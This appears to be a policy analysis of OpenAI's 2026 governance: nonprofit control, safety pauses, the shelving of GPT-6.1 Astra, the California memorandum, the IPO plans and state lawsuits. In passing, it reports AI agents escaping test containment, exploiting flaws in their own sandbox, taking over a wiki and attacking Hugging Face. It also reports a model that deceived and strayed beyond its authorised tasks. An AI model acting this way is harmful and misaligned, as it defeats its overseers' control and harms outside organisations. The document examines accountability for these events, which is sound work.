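The US government reviewed Astra before its release but couldn't have blocked it. The review was voluntary, and its terms are secret. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that the arrangement expressly isn't a system of advance approval and that, according to Brockman, the government asked for no changes. When reporters asked him how the process worked, he declined to explain for fear of misstating it.

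### A second pause and a shelved model

On September 20, OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because the new safeguards had failed to prevent a research model from gaining limited access to the internet. The pause lasted until October 1. In its November account of how it manages frontier risk, OpenAI said frontier training now runs without any live internet access.

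It is unclear who ordered this pause, or whether the committee asked for it. OpenAI had just been through the Hugging Face affair and probably would have seen a model on the internet as a problem without a new director's advice, so the fact that Christiano had joined eleven days earlier is weak evidence of his involvement.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 28). The model reportedly showed more deception and had difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

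This is the strongest example of restraint in 2026, because OpenAI gave up a planned product instead of just accepting a few weeks' delay. Jain's explanation suggests that the decision started with the company's own tests and safety staff. The committee may have approved it or even insisted on it, but its role is unclear. A model that deceives its users and ignores its instructions is also a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so shelving it is weaker evidence that OpenAI puts safety first than shelving a model customers would have loved.

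OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, presumably after the review it now requires before a release. It is unclear who made the final decision or what part the committee played in it.

### What employees could and couldn't stop

Employees had some success against senior management in 2026, though in a dispute about politics. According to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, Brockman and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against candidates who favour stricter AI regulation. Lovely used internal messages to describe how staff made Brockman back down. The account begins on June 1, when chief strategy officer Jason Kwon showed employees a draft blog post on OpenAI's approach to AI policy.

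Brockman eventually told staff that he had no plans to give the second half of the money, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). The first $25 million had already gone to the group. The money was Brockman's own, and dropping a donation costs OpenAI nothing, so the episode is weak evidence of whether employees could stop a release. It does show that OpenAI's leaders still worry about what their staff think of them.

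Leaving is a stronger form of pressure. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) listed four recent departures in August:

- Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems;
- Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics;
- Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, who had led the mission alignment team;
- Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams.

Heidecke announced his departure days before the Hugging Face attack. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that even more researchers would have left without the August pause. If he is right, fear of losing staff helped produce the pause. Safety researchers are hard to replace, and OpenAI needs them to show that its models are ready to sell.

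OpenAI also put pressure on safety researchers, firing Korbak, Wang and Balesni in the week that Brockman's retreat became public. It told the Wall Street Journal that they had broken its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". According to Nolan, the company alleged that they had shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation, and at least some of the material concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure.

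OpenAI had good reason to keep that design secret, because its agents had just broken into its own systems. But Korbak said he had been OpenAI's technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, so his dismissal could make the next person in that job more wary of outside investigators.

Congressman Greg Casar said it looked as though OpenAI was firing whistleblowers. The law probably doesn't protect the three as whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, said that California protects employees who raise concerns with the government or inside the company, but that he knew of no law covering disclosures to private safety groups. He withheld judgment on whether the dismissals were right. An OpenAI employee who thinks management is ignoring a danger can therefore go to the committee or to Bonta with some legal protection, which makes it more important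 that the committee listens.

Senior managers also seem to have disagreed about where the company should go. In November, The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* described a coming "showdown" over AI safety. It reported that Brockman had phoned the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, in August to tell her her time at OpenAI was ending, after eight months in the job. A cybersecurity business would sell the same skills that made Astra a Critical model, and the more OpenAI earns from them, the more it will lose if the committee holds a model back.

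### The outside assessors

In November, OpenAI let in four organisations, including METR, as assessors. They should be able to do better than the summer's investigation, because people already inside a company can notice a problem before it becomes a scandal.

But OpenAI's management invited the assessors and set their terms, which looked narrower than Altman had promised. A bad assessment also doesn't stop anything unless someone with authority acts on it. The arrangement would be a much stronger check if the assessors reported directly to the committee and could trace a decision to the person who made it. Somebody should have been able to trace the advice of June 27 in this way.

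### Did the structure work, or did the pressure?

The table lists the main decisions with what came before each of them.

| Decision | What came before it | Who explained it publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Resume hacking evaluations, July 7 | A crashed server and a repair | Nobody at the time |
| Pause training and slow Astra, July and August | The Hugging Face disclosure; Astra's test results | OpenAI and Altman |
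| Restart the largest run, August 28 | New security requirements | OpenAI |
| Release GPT-6 Astra, September 3 | New safeguards and a voluntary government review | OpenAI, Brockman and research executives |
| Pause training again, September 20 | A research model reached the internet | OpenAI |
| Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor results in alignment tests | Jain |
| Release GPT-6.2 Astra, November | Stricter internal reviews | OpenAI |

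A defender of the structure would point out that OpenAI held models back several times, at considerable expense. It followed a written rule when it slowed down in August. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after a failed test that no outsider had seen, so public exposure can't easily explain that decision. Helen Toner, who voted to fire Altman in 2023 and has little reason to flatter him, called the August pause a positive sign. She argued that pacing AI development should mean taking the time needed to meet a safety standard rather than waiting for a fixed period.

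The committee may also have done a lot out of public view. The public learned of its two formal requests for delays only because Kolter had to testify in court. Even daily calls between Kolter and Altman in August might not have been apparent from OpenAI's announcements.

The case against the structure rests mainly on what happened before July 16. OpenAI's staff had noticed agents on the open internet, an alert and a crash, but the evaluations continued. The Foundation had the same legal powers in June as in August, but by August Hugging Face had made the matter public and OpenAI could no longer treat its agents' behaviour as a technical nuisance.

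OpenAI was also slow to disclose other incidents. Nolan writes that the company reportedly knew for months that its agents had taken over a German wiki site, but admitted this only after independent researchers revealed it. By early October it had warned more than 100 organisations about its agents' misbehaviour. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that OpenAI's management needed to take responsibility. California's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and by mid-November the state had sued it.

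The timing doesn't prove that exposure caused the pauses. OpenAI's managers also learned in July how serious the problem was, and sensible people would have slowed down then even if nobody else had found out. They had selfish reasons too, because OpenAI hopes to sell shares, and that would be harder if its products were attacking strangers.

On balance, the evidence suggests that management decided throughout whether to slow down, and did so far more readily once outsiders were watching. Written rules and internal tests also mattered, especially for Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra, but the managers who applied them worked for Altman. There is no public example from these months of the committee stopping something that management wanted to do. Such an example would be the clearest evidence of nonprofit control, and the committee's best opportunity to step in would have been on July 7.

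Secrecy is a poor explanation for the nonprofit's absence from accounts of these events. OpenAI could have said that the committee approved the restart of training or reviewed Astra's release without revealing anything useful to an attacker. It had good reason to do so, because critics were asking whether the nonprofit controlled anything. When the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment on September 9, it described the committee as governing safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI". It did not mention the Hugging Face break-in or the Critical model that OpenAI had released six days earlier.

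## Could the Foundation's control be weakened or given up?

No investor can take the Class N stock from the Foundation, but the Foundation can give it up. Paragraph 2 of OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General lets the Foundation's board decide when, "if ever", to do so. Six of the eleven directors' votes would presumably be enough, and seven of the current directors were already on the board in December 2024, when it planned to end nonprofit control.

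The table shows the main ways the Foundation's control could end or shrink.

| What could happen | Who must agree | What California's attorney general gets |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation gives up its Class N stock | The Foundation's board | No notice that the memorandum clearly requires |
| The company amends its certificate to reduce the Class N rights | The company's board, its shareholders and the Foundation | 21 days' notice, and experts at the Foundation's expense |
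| A buyer takes over the company | The buyer, the company's board, usually its shareholders, and the Foundation | The same |
| OpenAI reduces the Safety and Security Committee's authority | The Foundation's board, and the company if their contract changes | Advance notice with no minimum period, and a copy of the changed contract |
| The Foundation leaves its powers unused | Nobody | Only what comes out in meetings and annual reports |

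The Foundation's directors could prevent all of these. Requiring several parties to agree is a weaker check than it looks, because the same nine people could propose an amendment as company directors and then approve it as Foundation directors.

### Giving up the Class N stock

The Foundation can choose the company's directors and use its six vetoes only while it holds Class N stock. If it lost or gave up that stock, it would lose all these powers at once. The company and its shareholders could then rewrite the certificate, including the mission-only rule, and the Foundation could not block the change. OpenAI's promise to California that the company's mission would match the Foundation's would remain in force, because the memorandum containing it ends only if both sides agree in writing.

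The Safety and Security Committee might keep its right to approve the company's safety decisions even if the Foundation no longer held the stock, because that right comes from a separate contract. According to Delaware News (2025), OpenAI also agreed to keep the committee at the Foundation. Even so, the committee would be trying to hold back models at a company whose directors had been chosen by investors.

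The Foundation's board might one day have a good reason to give up control. If OpenAI fell far behind its rivals, the power to choose its directors would do little to make AGI go well, and the Foundation might achieve more by selling that power and spending the money. That argument would be very weak today because OpenAI is one of the leading developers, and an attorney general could sue the Foundation's directors for breaching their duty to the mission if they gave up control now.

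Bonta might have to act after the Foundation has given up its Class N stock, though, because paragraph 19 of the memorandum doesn't include that among the decisions that require 21 days' notice. He could argue that giving up the stock is a "change of control", which is on the list. This seems right in ordinary English, since different people would then choose the board. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that paragraph 19 covers changes the Foundation consents to, not its own decisions, and that the list omits giving up the stock even though paragraph 2 mentions it. A sensible board would give notice anyway, but the memorandum should have required it.

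### What 21 days' notice gives the attorney general

When paragraph 19 does apply, the Foundation must send Bonta "all material facts" he needs to evaluate the decision. He can ask for more information, and the Foundation must provide it promptly. The 21 days start only when the notice is complete. A notice that arrives after 5 p.m. or on a weekend counts from the next business day.

For example, if the Foundation sent a complete notice at 6 p.m. on Friday, December 18, 2026, it would count as arriving on Monday, December 21. The Foundation could consent on January 11. The period would include Christmas and New Year because the memorandum doesn't limit it to working days.

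Bonta alone decides whether to hire experts under paragraph 20, and the Foundation pays their fees and his office's administrative costs. These costs have no fixed limit, but they must be reasonable and necessary, and he must try not to duplicate work.

Three weeks is very little time to value a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Bonta's office spent about a year on OpenAI's restructuring. His best way to get more time would be to argue that the notice was incomplete, so the 21 days hadn't started.

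The memorandum doesn't give him a veto. Paragraph 20 refers to the cost of "making the determination", which suggests he would approve or reject the transaction, but no paragraph sets out what happens if he rejects it. The Foundation could go ahead unless he changed the directors' minds or persuaded a court to stop them.

This may matter less than it seems for a large deal. Bonta had no express veto over the recapitalization either, but OpenAI still accepted his conditions because a lawsuit could have delayed the deal and cost the company billions in investment. A buyer would also be reluctant to pay while California was suing to stop the sale. A lawsuit would be less of a threat to a low-profile change that no investor was waiting for.

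The notice requirement also covers less than the Foundation's vetoes. The company needs the Foundation's approval to sell material assets, for example, but if it sold a large division and stayed under the same control, paragraph 19 wouldn't require the Foundation to tell Bonta first.

### Leaving the powers unused

The Foundation could also keep all its powers but stop using them. Nobody would have to approve this, and the attorneys general might not notice. The committee's two formal requests for delay show that the Foundation hasn't completely stopped using its powers. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the first year, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent.

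Leaving the stock unused is reversible, unlike giving it up, because a later board could start using it again. But starting again would become harder with time. If the Foundation had never dismissed a company director, the directors would know that investors would treat the first dismissal as a crisis.

### Control without a financial stake

The Foundation's power to choose the company's directors comes from the Class N stock, so neither selling its ordinary shares nor dilution by new shares would affect that power. Dilution has probably already reduced the Foundation's stake from 26 to 22.3 percent. If OpenAI raised another $20 billion by selling new shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, including the new money, the stake would fall to about 21.9 percent.

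Investors have reason to dislike control without a financial stake. A controlling shareholder with a large stake loses money when its decisions lower the share price. If the Foundation sold its ordinary shares but kept control, its directors could halt a product worth billions and the charity would lose no money. Aguilar and Bracy warn investors about this possibility.

Charity advocates have nearly the opposite worry, that the Foundation depends too much on OpenAI. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that includes Aguilar and Bracy, planned to press the Foundation to diversify its assets in case the AI bubble bursts. That is sensible advice for any charity with nearly all its money in one company, but every OpenAI share the Foundation sold would bring it closer to the situation that the coalition's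 members warn investors about.

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen has objected that the structure shields the company from its other shareholders. A sale of the Foundation's shares would also strengthen that objection, because the Foundation's directors would have even less reason to care how well the company did.

However, selling would help the mission in one way, because the directors could judge a risky model more impartially if the Foundation no longer got richer with the company. Whether this would be worth the loss of financial discipline depends mostly on how seriously the directors take the mission.

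### A stake for the US government

In July 2026, OpenAI reportedly proposed that several AI companies give the Trump administration a 5 percent stake. Not For Private Gain found in September that OpenAI hadn't said whether it would issue new shares for this or transfer existing ones, possibly the Foundation's.

At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 5 percent stake was worth $42.6 billion. If the company issued new shares to provide that stake, every existing owner's percentage would shrink, and the Foundation's would fall from 22.3 to about 21.2 percent, a loss of roughly $9.5 billion. If all the shares came from the Foundation, its stake would fall to 17.3 percent and it would lose the full $42.6 billion.

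Not For Private Gain objects that using the Foundation's shares would also favour OpenAI over its competitors, because OpenAI's other investors would escape dilution. The Foundation would be paying for the company's relations with the government. Its directors would have to explain how such a gift helped AGI benefit all of humanity. However, paragraph 19 wouldn't require them to notify California, because it doesn't cover gifts or sales of the Foundation's ordinary shares.

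Neither version would give the government the right to choose directors. The company would need the Foundation's written approval to create shares with that right.

### The planned share listing

OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public for the first time in an initial public offering (IPO). Aguilar and Bracy wrote in July 2026 that the company had filed its initial paperwork, but it doesn't appear to have published a prospectus, the document that tells buyers about a company's finances, ownership and risks.

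The expected date of OpenAI's public listing has moved several times. In August, the company's finance chief told employees that it would be public in 2027 or sooner. In September, Altman ruled out 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment" because of the company's work on safety and alignment (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*). In November, Brockman told a conference that OpenAI expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

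By December 1, OpenAI was aiming to go public in the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company was also trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a $1.25 trillion valuation. In September it had sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it expected. Altman's safety explanation for the delay may well be true, but weak demand is another good reason to wait.

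Selling ordinary shares to the public wouldn't by itself end the Foundation's control. But companies commonly rewrite their certificates of incorporation just before they list, and OpenAI's changes could weaken that control. If the new certificate gave public shareholders a vote for directors or materially weakened the Class N rights, the Foundation would have to approve it and give Bonta 21 days' notice.

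OpenAI hasn't published the committee's contract, so outsiders can't check whether it ends automatically when the company goes public, as startups' agreements with their investors often do. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights will survive the IPO. It also wants the Foundation to publish its written approval if the IPO requires any of the six steps the Foundation can veto. There is no public sign that OpenAI has given either assurance.

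### The letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission

EyesOnOpenAI, which has more than 50 member organisations, wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates share sales, urging it to make OpenAI disclose each of its governance risks and what they could cost investors. Aguilar and Bracy argue that the SEC should pause the IPO or attach conditions until OpenAI does so. They say OpenAI would be the first charity of its type to take a company it controls public, and they criticise SEC proposals to require less disclosure from the most valuable companies.

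OpenAI would have to describe the Class N stock in its prospectus anyway, so the letter would mainly affect how much detail it gives. Good disclosure would help investors, and it would also help the mission, because public shareholders who had read a clear warning that the mission came first, like the one investors in the capped-profit company signed, would have little reason to complain when the directors held back a model. But because the SEC's job is to protect investors, it can't require the Foundation to keep control, even though it can make OpenAI explain how the Foundation might give it up.

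Ten state attorneys general, led by Montana's Austin Knudsen, wrote to the SEC in May about Altman's investments in companies that do business with OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) reports that they worried state pension funds would be "forced buyers", because the funds invest through pooled funds that would include OpenAI. Their pensioners would then own part of a company whose directors they couldn't elect.

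EyesOnOpenAI also wants Bonta to act before the listing. In a letter described by the Economic Security Project, it asked him for an independent valuation of the charity's assets and a review of whether the Foundation's governance is independent enough. After the listing, giving the Foundation a larger stake would take value from public investors who had bought shares on the existing terms.

### How Anthropic divided control

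Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, went public on November 19, 2026. Like OpenAI, it is a public benefit corporation, but its founders share control with an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Stokel-Walker explains that the trust, designed for five trustees with no financial interest in the company, can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The founders control the vote on the other three.

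*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of common stock, only one of which the public can buy. According to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and six other founders hold a single Class F share through a company they own, which gives them 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters.

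Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Frazier also hadn't found an explicit rule on who decides whether to release a dangerous model. OpenAI is clearer on this, because its committee has written authority to halt a release.

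The two companies also treat their leaders differently. Amodei helps control most shareholder votes, but he isn't one of the trustees, who choose four directors, a majority of the board. Those four could presumably dismiss him if they agreed. One of their seats was vacant in October, before the listing, and loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the vacancy made ties possible and that the chief executive could break them.

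Investors can't vote to abolish the Foundation, and Altman has a personal reason to keep it in control. He sits on the Foundation's board, which chooses every director of the company he runs. If the Foundation gave up its Class N stock, he would answer to directors chosen by Microsoft and other investors. He reportedly owns no OpenAI shares, so he would have no vote in that choice.

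## Have the conditions been kept, and who can enforce them?

OpenAI appears to have kept most of the conditions that outsiders can check. The main exception is its first annual public report, which was due around the end of October 2026 and doesn't seem to have been published. California and Delaware can both go to court if OpenAI breaks its promises, but the California memorandum contains no penalties. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, under consumer protection and public nuisance law.

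### What critics found in September 2026

The most detailed check on OpenAI's compliance is Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review. Its five authors work for two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, and regard the restructuring as a loss for the public. They had only public information and generally presumed compliance where they found no sign of a breach.

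| Rating | Number | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | California headquarters; the Foundation's Class N powers; the unchanged mission; the published Charter; the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Duties of the Foundation's directors; charitable assets in California; the six vetoes; the committee's approval right; its chair's observer seat; meetings with the attorneys general; 21 days' notice; training for dual directors |
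| Partially compliant | 1 | Protection of teenagers |
| Uncertain | 1 | Governance policies and independent board committees |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The mission-only rule; free staff and resources for the Foundation; a majority of independent directors |
| Not yet due | 2 | A second director who serves only the Foundation; the annual report |

OpenAI can keep four of the five confirmed conditions simply by staying in San Francisco, leaving the Foundation's shares and the mission alone, and keeping the Charter on its website. The assessment of the committee's power to halt releases relies on Kolter's testimony about two formal requests for delay.

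A rating of "presumed compliant" means little more than that nobody outside has seen a breach. OpenAI's leaders are presumed to meet the attorneys general regularly, for example, but neither side has said how often they meet or what they discuss. Bonta's staff can check some conditions that the public can't, because they know whether those meetings happen and whether OpenAI has sent them the committee's contract.

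The authors most doubt that OpenAI has kept three of the conditions, but it would have a decent defence on each if Bonta took it to court. The mission-only condition requires the company's certificate to contain the rule, and it does. The authors question whether OpenAI followed the rule in the weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, when the people making the decisions may not have been directors. Under the second condition, the company has to supply only the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, so it may have broken no promise if the Foundation never asked for safety staff. On the third, the company's own board decides which of its members are independent.

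OpenAI could also easily argue that it has kept the condition on teenagers. It introduced parental controls in September 2025 and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. Child safety experts have questioned whether these measures work, but the condition doesn't set a standard that the measures must meet.

The condition on conflict of interest policies may matter more than its "uncertain" rating suggests. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the California memorandum, and Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all owned shares in Cerebras. Altman also has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company that has been negotiating to sell power to OpenAI. The report card, compiled by critics, calls this a pattern of self-dealing.

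Deals like these can be proper if the people with a stake disclose it and leave the decision to others. OpenAI hasn't published its policy or explained how it approved the contract, so outsiders can't tell whether that happened. The Cerebras stake is particularly awkward for D'Angelo because he presumably still sits on the committee that can hold back OpenAI's models, while Cerebras, with its $20 billion contract, has an interest in OpenAI's growth.

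### Did OpenAI remove safety from its mission?

The report card marks OpenAI down for removing safety from its mission, while Not For Private Gain found the condition on the mission satisfied. Fortune (2026) traced the mission's changes through OpenAI's filings and reported that the current version does not mention safety. The two reviews can both be right, because the memorandum protects the wording in the Foundation's certificate as it stood at the recapitalization, and OpenAI has announced no change since then.

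The scholar Alnoor Ebrahim told Fortune that it will be hard to hold either board accountable for safety when neither organisation's mission mentions it. The mission-only rule partly addresses this concern, but it refers directors to a mission that doesn't contain the word "safety". A director could still argue that an unsafe AGI wouldn't benefit all of humanity, and a judge would probably agree.

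### The two duties that fell due in October

OpenAI met the first deadline seven weeks early. Christiano joined the Foundation's board on September 9 and, like Kolter, has no seat on the company's board. The report card counts the condition as met, but calls the appointment the bare minimum and suggests that OpenAI may have timed it for publicity.

The wording of the California memorandum leaves a small doubt about whether Christiano counts. Paragraph 14 requires at least one "current" Foundation director, besides the committee's chair, to serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano wasn't a director in October 2025, so read literally, the condition requires one of the people who sat on both boards then to leave the company's board. OpenAI can answer that "current" means in office when the deadline arrives. The Delaware Department of Justice described the condition as having at least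 two Foundation directors who aren't on the company's board, and Christiano clearly qualifies under that description.

The difference affects how independent the Foundation's board is. In May 2026 the Foundation had eight directors. If OpenAI had then moved one of them off the company's board and appointed nobody new, two of the eight (25 percent) would have served only the Foundation. OpenAI instead added three people, two of them to both boards, so the share is now two of eleven (18 percent). But Christiano knows far more about AI safety than most of the people OpenAI could have moved, so Bonta would have had little reason to complain.

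The missing annual report is a clearer problem. Not For Private Gain found none in early September 2026, and there is no sign that the company has published one since. Paragraph 17 requires fully public reports "at least annually", which most people would take to mean by October 28, a year after the recapitalization. On that reading, the report was more than five weeks overdue by December 5. OpenAI could argue that the memorandum gives no date and that a report on a full year takes time to write.

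If the company has missed the deadline, this would be the easiest breach to prove, because a court wouldn't have to judge anyone's motives. It would also be the easiest to fix. Not For Private Gain wants the report to explain:

- how the committee learned of safety incidents, and what it did about them;
- how much money, staff and access to models the committee has received, in specific numbers;
- when dual directors have faced a conflict between their two roles, and what they decided;
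- which company directors count as independent, and by what standard.

California is suing OpenAI over its safety practices, and the state's lawyers could use anything in the report as evidence, so OpenAI now has another reason to be vague about this.

### What a court could order

The California memorandum works much like a contract. Under paragraph 24, disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court. Under paragraph 27, the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, so OpenAI can't cancel it on its own, even after selling shares to the public. A future attorney general would inherit the agreement, since Bonta entered into it on behalf of the people of California.

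The memorandum sets no fines. If OpenAI refused to publish an annual report, Bonta would probably ask a judge to order its publication. He couldn't easily claim damages, because a missing report causes California no measurable financial loss. OpenAI would risk serious punishment only if it then disobeyed the order.

It is less clear whom the judge could order to act. California Attorney General Rob Bonta made the agreement with the Foundation, but several of its promises are about what the company will do, such as publish reports and have a majority of independent directors. Bonta could sue the Foundation for failing to make the company comply. He could also argue that the agreement binds the company directly, because it defines "OpenAI" as the Foundation and its subsidiaries. Renny Hwang, a deputy general counsel at the company, signed the agreement for the Foundation, including its promises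 about overseeing the company.

On paper, the most serious threat is in paragraph 22. Bonta agreed not to object to the recapitalization on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate information and left out nothing material. If he found that OpenAI had misled him, he could challenge the recapitalization itself. But breaking a promise in 2026 wouldn't by itself show that OpenAI had lied in 2025. Investors have also put $122 billion into the new structure since then, and a judge would be very reluctant to undo it.

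If OpenAI broke a commitment to Delaware, Jennings could argue that the basis for her Statement of No Objection no longer held, but she would probably rely mostly on her general power to sue the directors of a Delaware charity. Delaware's Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose and protect its assets.

California has a similar general power, and paragraph 28 of the memorandum preserves all of Bonta's other rights. In principle, a judge can order a charity's directors to change course, remove them, or make them repay the charity for losses they caused. This power is much broader than the conditions because it covers misconduct nobody anticipated in 2025. The conditions are easier to enforce, because it is simpler to show that a report is missing than that a director was disloyal.

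### Can any of these remedies reach Altman?

Altman isn't a party to the memorandum, and its conditions set no consequences for him if OpenAI breaks them. The states and private plaintiffs have other ways to take legal action against him.

| Legal route | Who can use it | Does it reach Altman personally? |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the California memorandum | California's attorney general | No |
| Breach of duty by the Foundation's directors | Either attorney general | Yes, as one of eleven directors |
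| Breach of the company's certificate | Shareholders, if a court lets them sue | Yes, as a director, but he would rarely have to pay damages |
| Consumer protection and public nuisance law | State attorneys general | Florida has sued him; California has not |
| Product liability | People who say ChatGPT harmed them | Yes, in some cases |

The duty to the mission applies to Altman when he acts as a Foundation director. He does most of his work at OpenAI as the company's chief executive, so a state that wanted to hold him to that duty would have to connect an executive decision to something he did or failed to do on the Foundation's board.

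A court order against OpenAI would affect him more directly. Such orders generally bind an organisation's officers as well as the organisation itself, so a chief executive who knowingly defied one could be in contempt of court even if nobody had sued him.

The Florida Attorney General's Office sued Altman and several OpenAI entities, including the Foundation, on June 1, 2026, under the state's consumer protection statute and common law. According to PPC Land (2026), the state is seeking civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, damages, a court order and the surrender of profits from Altman and five OpenAI entities. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that Florida accuses both Altman and OpenAI of breaking the consumer protection statute, but only OpenAI of fraudulent misrepresentation. Florida had also opened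 a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April over the alleged use of ChatGPT by the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by saying it was adding more safeguards for minors, including a tool to predict users' ages.

Private plaintiffs have also named Altman as a defendant. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a product liability case in San Francisco, names him along with the Foundation and two of its businesses. Lawsuits like this could cost Altman money, which a breach of the conditions would not. But they concern harm from a product, so the outcome need not depend on whether anyone neglected the Foundation's mission.

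### How California came to sue

California was investigating OpenAI before the state announced any inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Aguilar and Bracy reported on July 22, 2026, that Bonta's office had confirmed an ongoing investigation in response to their coalition's public records request. They published this the morning after OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the investigation almost certainly began before the disclosure and concerned something else. They didn't report what it was about.

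Other states reacted quickly to the attack. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (August 4, 2026), several attorneys general wrote that OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe put their states at imminent risk and that they intended to take "decisive action". In September, Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, reports that he served a subpoena on September 30 and that his department was also monitoring whether the rest of the AI industry complied with California law. He sued less than seven weeks after serving the subpoena.

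Delaware Attorney General Jennings has been quieter. When she approved the recapitalization, she said she and Bonta had an ongoing duty to hold OpenAI accountable, "including and especially" for safety. But she doesn't appear to have sued OpenAI or announced a finding that it broke a condition.

### What the lawsuit relies on

California Attorney General Bonta is suing the Foundation and the company. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws on its cover: the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a statute on public nuisances, which are activities that interfere with the rights of a whole community. The cover doesn't cite charity law, and the opening pages, which set out the state's case, don't mention the memorandum.

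They argue that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. They also allege that it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that its culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The state says OpenAI has admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

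Consumer protection law suits this case better than the memorandum does. None of the 21 conditions forbids reckless testing. To use the mission-only rule, Bonta would have to show what directors had considered, and they may have considered nothing. Under the Unfair Competition Law, which also carries penalties, he can rely on what OpenAI did and what it told the public.

The choice doesn't stop Bonta from using the memorandum later. The Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that are unlawful under other statutes, so the state could try to add a breach of charity law to the same case. The lawsuit may also produce evidence for a claim about the mission. If the minutes showed that nobody had told the committee about the escaped agents, Bonta could ask whether the Foundation's directors had taken enough care.

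OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards.

Pusateri is right that models from other companies, Anthropic and Meta, also got into other organisations' systems in 2026. But Not For Private Gain attributes those incidents to test environments that an outside vendor had set up wrongly, whereas OpenAI's agents found and exploited unknown flaws in OpenAI's own containment, and hundreds of them worked together. His point is a better argument for suing more companies than for not suing OpenAI.

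### What the state could win

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices and remove the danger to the public. It also wants OpenAI to repay money and surrender any profits from the alleged violations, and it seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

The size of the penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted once against each of the two defendants, the total would be 80 × $2,500 × 2, or $400,000. Not For Private Gain says the agents took over 17,000 separate actions against Hugging Face, and counting each of those would bring the total to about $85 million, or 0.01 percent of OpenAI's March 2026 valuation. The total could be far larger if the court counted every user OpenAI misled.

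The court order probably matters more than the money. A judge could set rules for how OpenAI contains and monitors its models during testing, where the committee's authority is least certain. If OpenAI broke those rules, Bonta could return to the same judge without proving his whole case again.

Suing the Foundation is odd because Bonta is responsible for protecting its charitable assets, and any penalty would come out of them. He could reply that the Foundation controls the company and promised to oversee its safety, so it should be held accountable for the result. If he wins, the Foundation's directors will find it much harder to treat safety as the company's job.

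### Did OpenAI withhold information from the state?

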